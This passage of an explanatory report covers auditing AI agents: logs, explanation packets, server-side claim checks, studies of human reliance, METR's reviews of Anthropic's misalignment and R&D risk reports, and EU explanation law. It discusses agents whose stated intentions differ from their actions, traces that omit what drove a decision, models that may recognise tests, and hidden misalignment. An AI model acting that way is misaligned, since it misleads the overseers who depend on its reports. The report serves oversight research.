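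Selected evaluators sometimes get much more access than the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with developers, found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations.

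### What a log proves

An auditor can conclude from a complete and accurate log of the cancelled booking that the cancellation complied with the policy, because the log records the request, the purchase time that the look-up tool returned and the customer's "yes".

Auditors can also use the log to disprove a written explanation. If the agent says it looked up the purchase time but the log contains no such call, the explanation is false. But a log that matches the explanation doesn't confirm it, since an agent that cancels after any "yes" would have left the same log.

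All of this assumes that nobody has changed the log. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows that the log hasn't changed since the hash was first computed, but not that the log was complete then or that the look-up tool returned the right time.

A log is more useful if it also allows later tests. To rerun the cancellation with an older purchase date, an engineer needs the exact context, the model version, the sampling settings and a copy of the booking system as it was at the time. If the provider has retired that model version, the airline may be unable to find out what the action depended on, even with a perfect record of it.

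### What governance teams ask for

People who manage agents in large companies seem to care more about controlling actions than about explaining the model. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives involved in governance decisions. Of the executives, 80.2 percent rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 percent said the same of audit trails. Forty percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but this figure isn't comparable with the other two because it leaves out those who chose "critical".

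The interviewees first wanted an inventory of agents, because some companies have thousands and don't know who owns them. They also asked for a card describing each agent's owner, tools, permissions and level of autonomy, and for a graph of which agents and tools it can reach. While an agent runs, they wanted to see its reasoning steps, tool calls and current permissions, and to be able to stop it.

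A token attribution map wouldn't be enough to address one of their worries, which is that an agent often runs with the permissions of the person who built it. A healthcare practitioner explained that if someone with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, a colleague without that access can get the records through the agent. An accurate map of the agent's answer could still fail to show that the colleague had no right to see that answer.

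The survey item on audit trails combines two things in the phrase "tracing agent logic and sources". A log can record the sources an agent retrieved, but the agent's logic is harder to establish because the trace is the model's own account of it. Elsayed and Jones report that practitioners consider these traces a "gold-mine" for debugging because they show the steps the agent took to reach a decision. The traces may well be useful for that, but the cue experiments show that a trace can leave out what changed the answer.

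Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they propose that governance platforms generate the cards automatically. The company therefore has an interest in the survey's result, though this doesn't make the survey wrong. The paper also gives little detail on how the 370 executives were chosen, so the percentages are better evidence of what these respondents wanted than of what companies want in general.

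### Keeping the evidence with the explanation

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with its evidence and the results of reliability checks. For a simple text classifier, the explanation might be an attribution map, and the check would be whether the ranking of words stays similar when the input changes slightly. For an agent, the packet also records retrieved documents and changes to the agent's memory or plan.

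The main benefit is that a reader can compare what the agent wrote with what it did. Chaduvula and colleagues want the packet to link each stated intention to the action, tool result and state change that followed, and to flag any mismatch. If the airline's agent writes that it will wait for confirmation and then cancels immediately, the packet should make the mismatch obvious.

A flagged check in a packet doesn't always mean that the agent failed the task. On the τ-bench airline tasks, the GPT-5 judge flagged incorrect tool use in 45 percent of successful runs and 32 percent of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that this flag picks up minor errors that agents recover from. The judge flagged poor error recovery in 68 percent of runs in both groups, so that flag didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

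On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 48 percent of failed runs and in none of the successful ones. The paper calls this a decisive kind of failure. But only two of the 33 runs succeeded, and even if the flag were unrelated to success, there would be roughly a one in four chance that neither had it.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a similar packet, with a summary of the plan, the tool inputs and outputs, hashes of the evidence, and measures of compliance and fairness. Their paper is a survey and doesn't test the packet in a deployed system. The packet could save an auditor a lot of time, but its explanation is only as faithful as the method that produced it. An auditor could learn what the cancellation depended on from a packet that included a rerun with an older purchase date, but not from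 one with only a trace and a matching log.

### Checking claims against the server's facts

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a system that makes an agent state specific claims about an action and checks them before the agent acts. The system doesn't try to find out why the agent chose the action.

With each tool call, the agent submits a form that states the purpose, the tool, the policy rules it relies on, the expected effect, the level of risk, any uncertainty, and any untrusted text in its context. The server compares the form with facts it holds independently, such as a record of what the user authorised. It then chooses one of three outcomes:

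- **Allow**, if every claim matches and the action isn't high-risk.
- **Review**, if a claim is uncertain, some evidence is missing or the action is high-risk.
- **Deny**, if a claim contradicts an important fact, such as which record the user wanted to change.

The check works alongside ordinary access controls, and the strictest result wins:

final decision = strictest of (ordinary authorisation, claim check, controls on effects)

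A persuasive explanation therefore can't get an action through if the ordinary controls would block it. For amounts, the server requires

amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount authorised

Say a customer has authorised a refund of up to $200 and the agent claims it will refund at most $150. A call for $120 passes this test, but a call for $180 fails because it exceeds the agent's own claim, even though it is within the customer's limit.

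In the earlier case of the mistyped reservation number, the agent's claim, the customer's request and the tool call would all contain K7Q2MB, so the claim check might find nothing wrong. The ordinary authorisation check should catch the mistake, because the booking belongs to someone else. The form can include a readable summary of the agent's purpose, but the server never uses this or any other free text to make these decisions.

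Zhu and Wang compared the full check with three weaker versions on 136 invented scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. In a second test, which included 48 contradictory cases, they connected the system to software that could only draft actions.

| What the system checks | Contradictions allowed, of 96 | Contradictions passed on as drafts, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave some justification | 60 | 48 |
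| The form is complete and valid | 55 | 44 |
| The claims match the tool call | 35 | 28 |
| The claims also match the server's facts | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that requiring a justification alone provides little protection. The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because Zhu and Wang took the correct answers from the same rules the full check implements. They describe the result as evidence that the software follows its specification. An attacker might find contradictions that the specification doesn't cover.

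Models also have to fill in the form correctly. With four open models, the outcome was as expected in 71 of 96 first attempts, but this fell to 66 of 96 after the models got feedback and tried again. In a further test based on AgentDojo, the existing controls for high-risk actions already stopped all 12 attacks from going straight through. The claim check changed their outcome to a firm denial, which saves a reviewer work but didn't stop any additional attacks.

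The guarantee depends on the server's facts being correct, on every action going through the check, and on the server checking again when a person approves a draft. Zhu and Wang haven't tested this second check. If the server misinterprets what the customer authorised, it can approve the wrong action even when the claims are complete and all match.

Even a perfect check would not establish why the agent acted. The agent has to declare any untrusted text, such as an email from a stranger. The server can verify that the email was there, but it treats the agent's statement about whether the email influenced it as advisory. The agent that cancels after any "yes" could submit a correct form for a ticket bought this morning. If the server looks up the purchase time itself, it will stop that agent from cancelling an old ticket, which is probably what the airline cares about most, but the airline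 still won't know that its agent ignores the date.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation can also fail because of how people use it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The explanations gave supporting details that people can check against other information, but didn't describe how the model had reached its answer.

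Si and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier experiment, in which 80 people judged whether claims were true. They worked faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with retrieved passages and were similarly accurate, but they tended to trust explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both sides reduced this problem but did no better than the passages alone.

Expressions of uncertainty have had better results. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with the system less and got more questions right, though they still followed some of the wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The benefit also depends on the system expressing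 doubt when its answers are more likely to be wrong, and agents' stated confidence is often much too high.

The results for highlighted text are mixed. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations, including highlighted words, made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues later tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers who used an AI code-completion tool. Programmers worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the highlights marked tokens that a separate model predicted they would edit. Highlighting tokens the code-completion model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting.

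That second result suggests that LLM-FACETS, which colours tokens by their probability, would help more if its colours marked likely errors instead of unlikely wording. But 30 programmers is a small sample, and a coding error is different from an agent's unauthorised tool call.

None of these experiments asked people to review an agent's completed actions, and agents may create problems of their own. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that people may trust a result more because several agents agreed on it, or because the system calls one of them a specialist. If three agents all used the same faulty look-up tool, their agreement would be weak evidence that the purchase time was right. Jang and Sundar want explanations to cover whether the agents worked independently and how they settled disagreements. They also think ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps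 than most users can review. They ran no experiment, and they call for user studies to find out which explanations help.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor may also want to know whether a model is likely to cause serious harm across all its uses. This question is much broader than why an agent cancelled one booking, but the auditor has the same difficulty if most of the evidence comes from the organisation under review.

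In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this estimate with a chain of claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely given experience with earlier models, the way the company trained the new ones, and tests of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can't count as independent evidence because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

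Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence it described supported its conclusions, but could not check that evidence against Anthropic's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

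Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader following the same argument in the public report could have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

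Anthropic then gave METR more access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish.

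The first results under high access came out in November and concerned a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with more data, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

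Anthropic's announcement described narrow, predefined categories of redaction, but for the November assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence showed.

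In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are often too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the quality of the evaluators' work. She accepts that there are limits, and her example, a METR investigation of a security incident, included a description of its methods but not its prompts.

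The same applies to evidence about a single action. Suppose an airline reports how often its agent did not cancel when given an older purchase date. Auditors can check that count more easily than a statement that the agent relied on the 24-hour rule, provided that the airline supplies the altered inputs, the results and the model version.

### What EU law requires

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act bear directly on explanations. One, Article 13, requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for these systems must cover, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output, and how to collect and interpret the logs.

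Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not an agent that cancels airline tickets.

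Neither article mentions faithfulness to a model's computation or sets a test for it. It seems reasonable to argue that a false explanation doesn't help anyone interpret an output or give them a meaningful account of a decision, but that reading wouldn't establish what evidence an organisation needs to show that its explanation is true.

The Act originally set Articles 13 and 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not propose delaying Article 86 directly, but that article depends on the same classification of high-risk systems. Organisations should therefore check the amended text rather than rely on the original date.

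The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked.

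The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

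Of the three, this ruling comes closest to requiring faithfulness, because the explanation has to describe what the company did with the data. The ruling doesn't require an account of the network's internal mechanism. The court suggested explaining how the result depends on the data, which a company can test by changing the data and rerunning the system.

The case was about a credit score, so it doesn't settle what a company must provide when a language model makes the decision. But the ruling gives lenders good reason to be careful with an agent's written explanations. Suppose an agent refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's income was too low. She would easily understand that explanation, but if the agent would also have refused her with twice the income, the lender would not have told her how it actually used her data.
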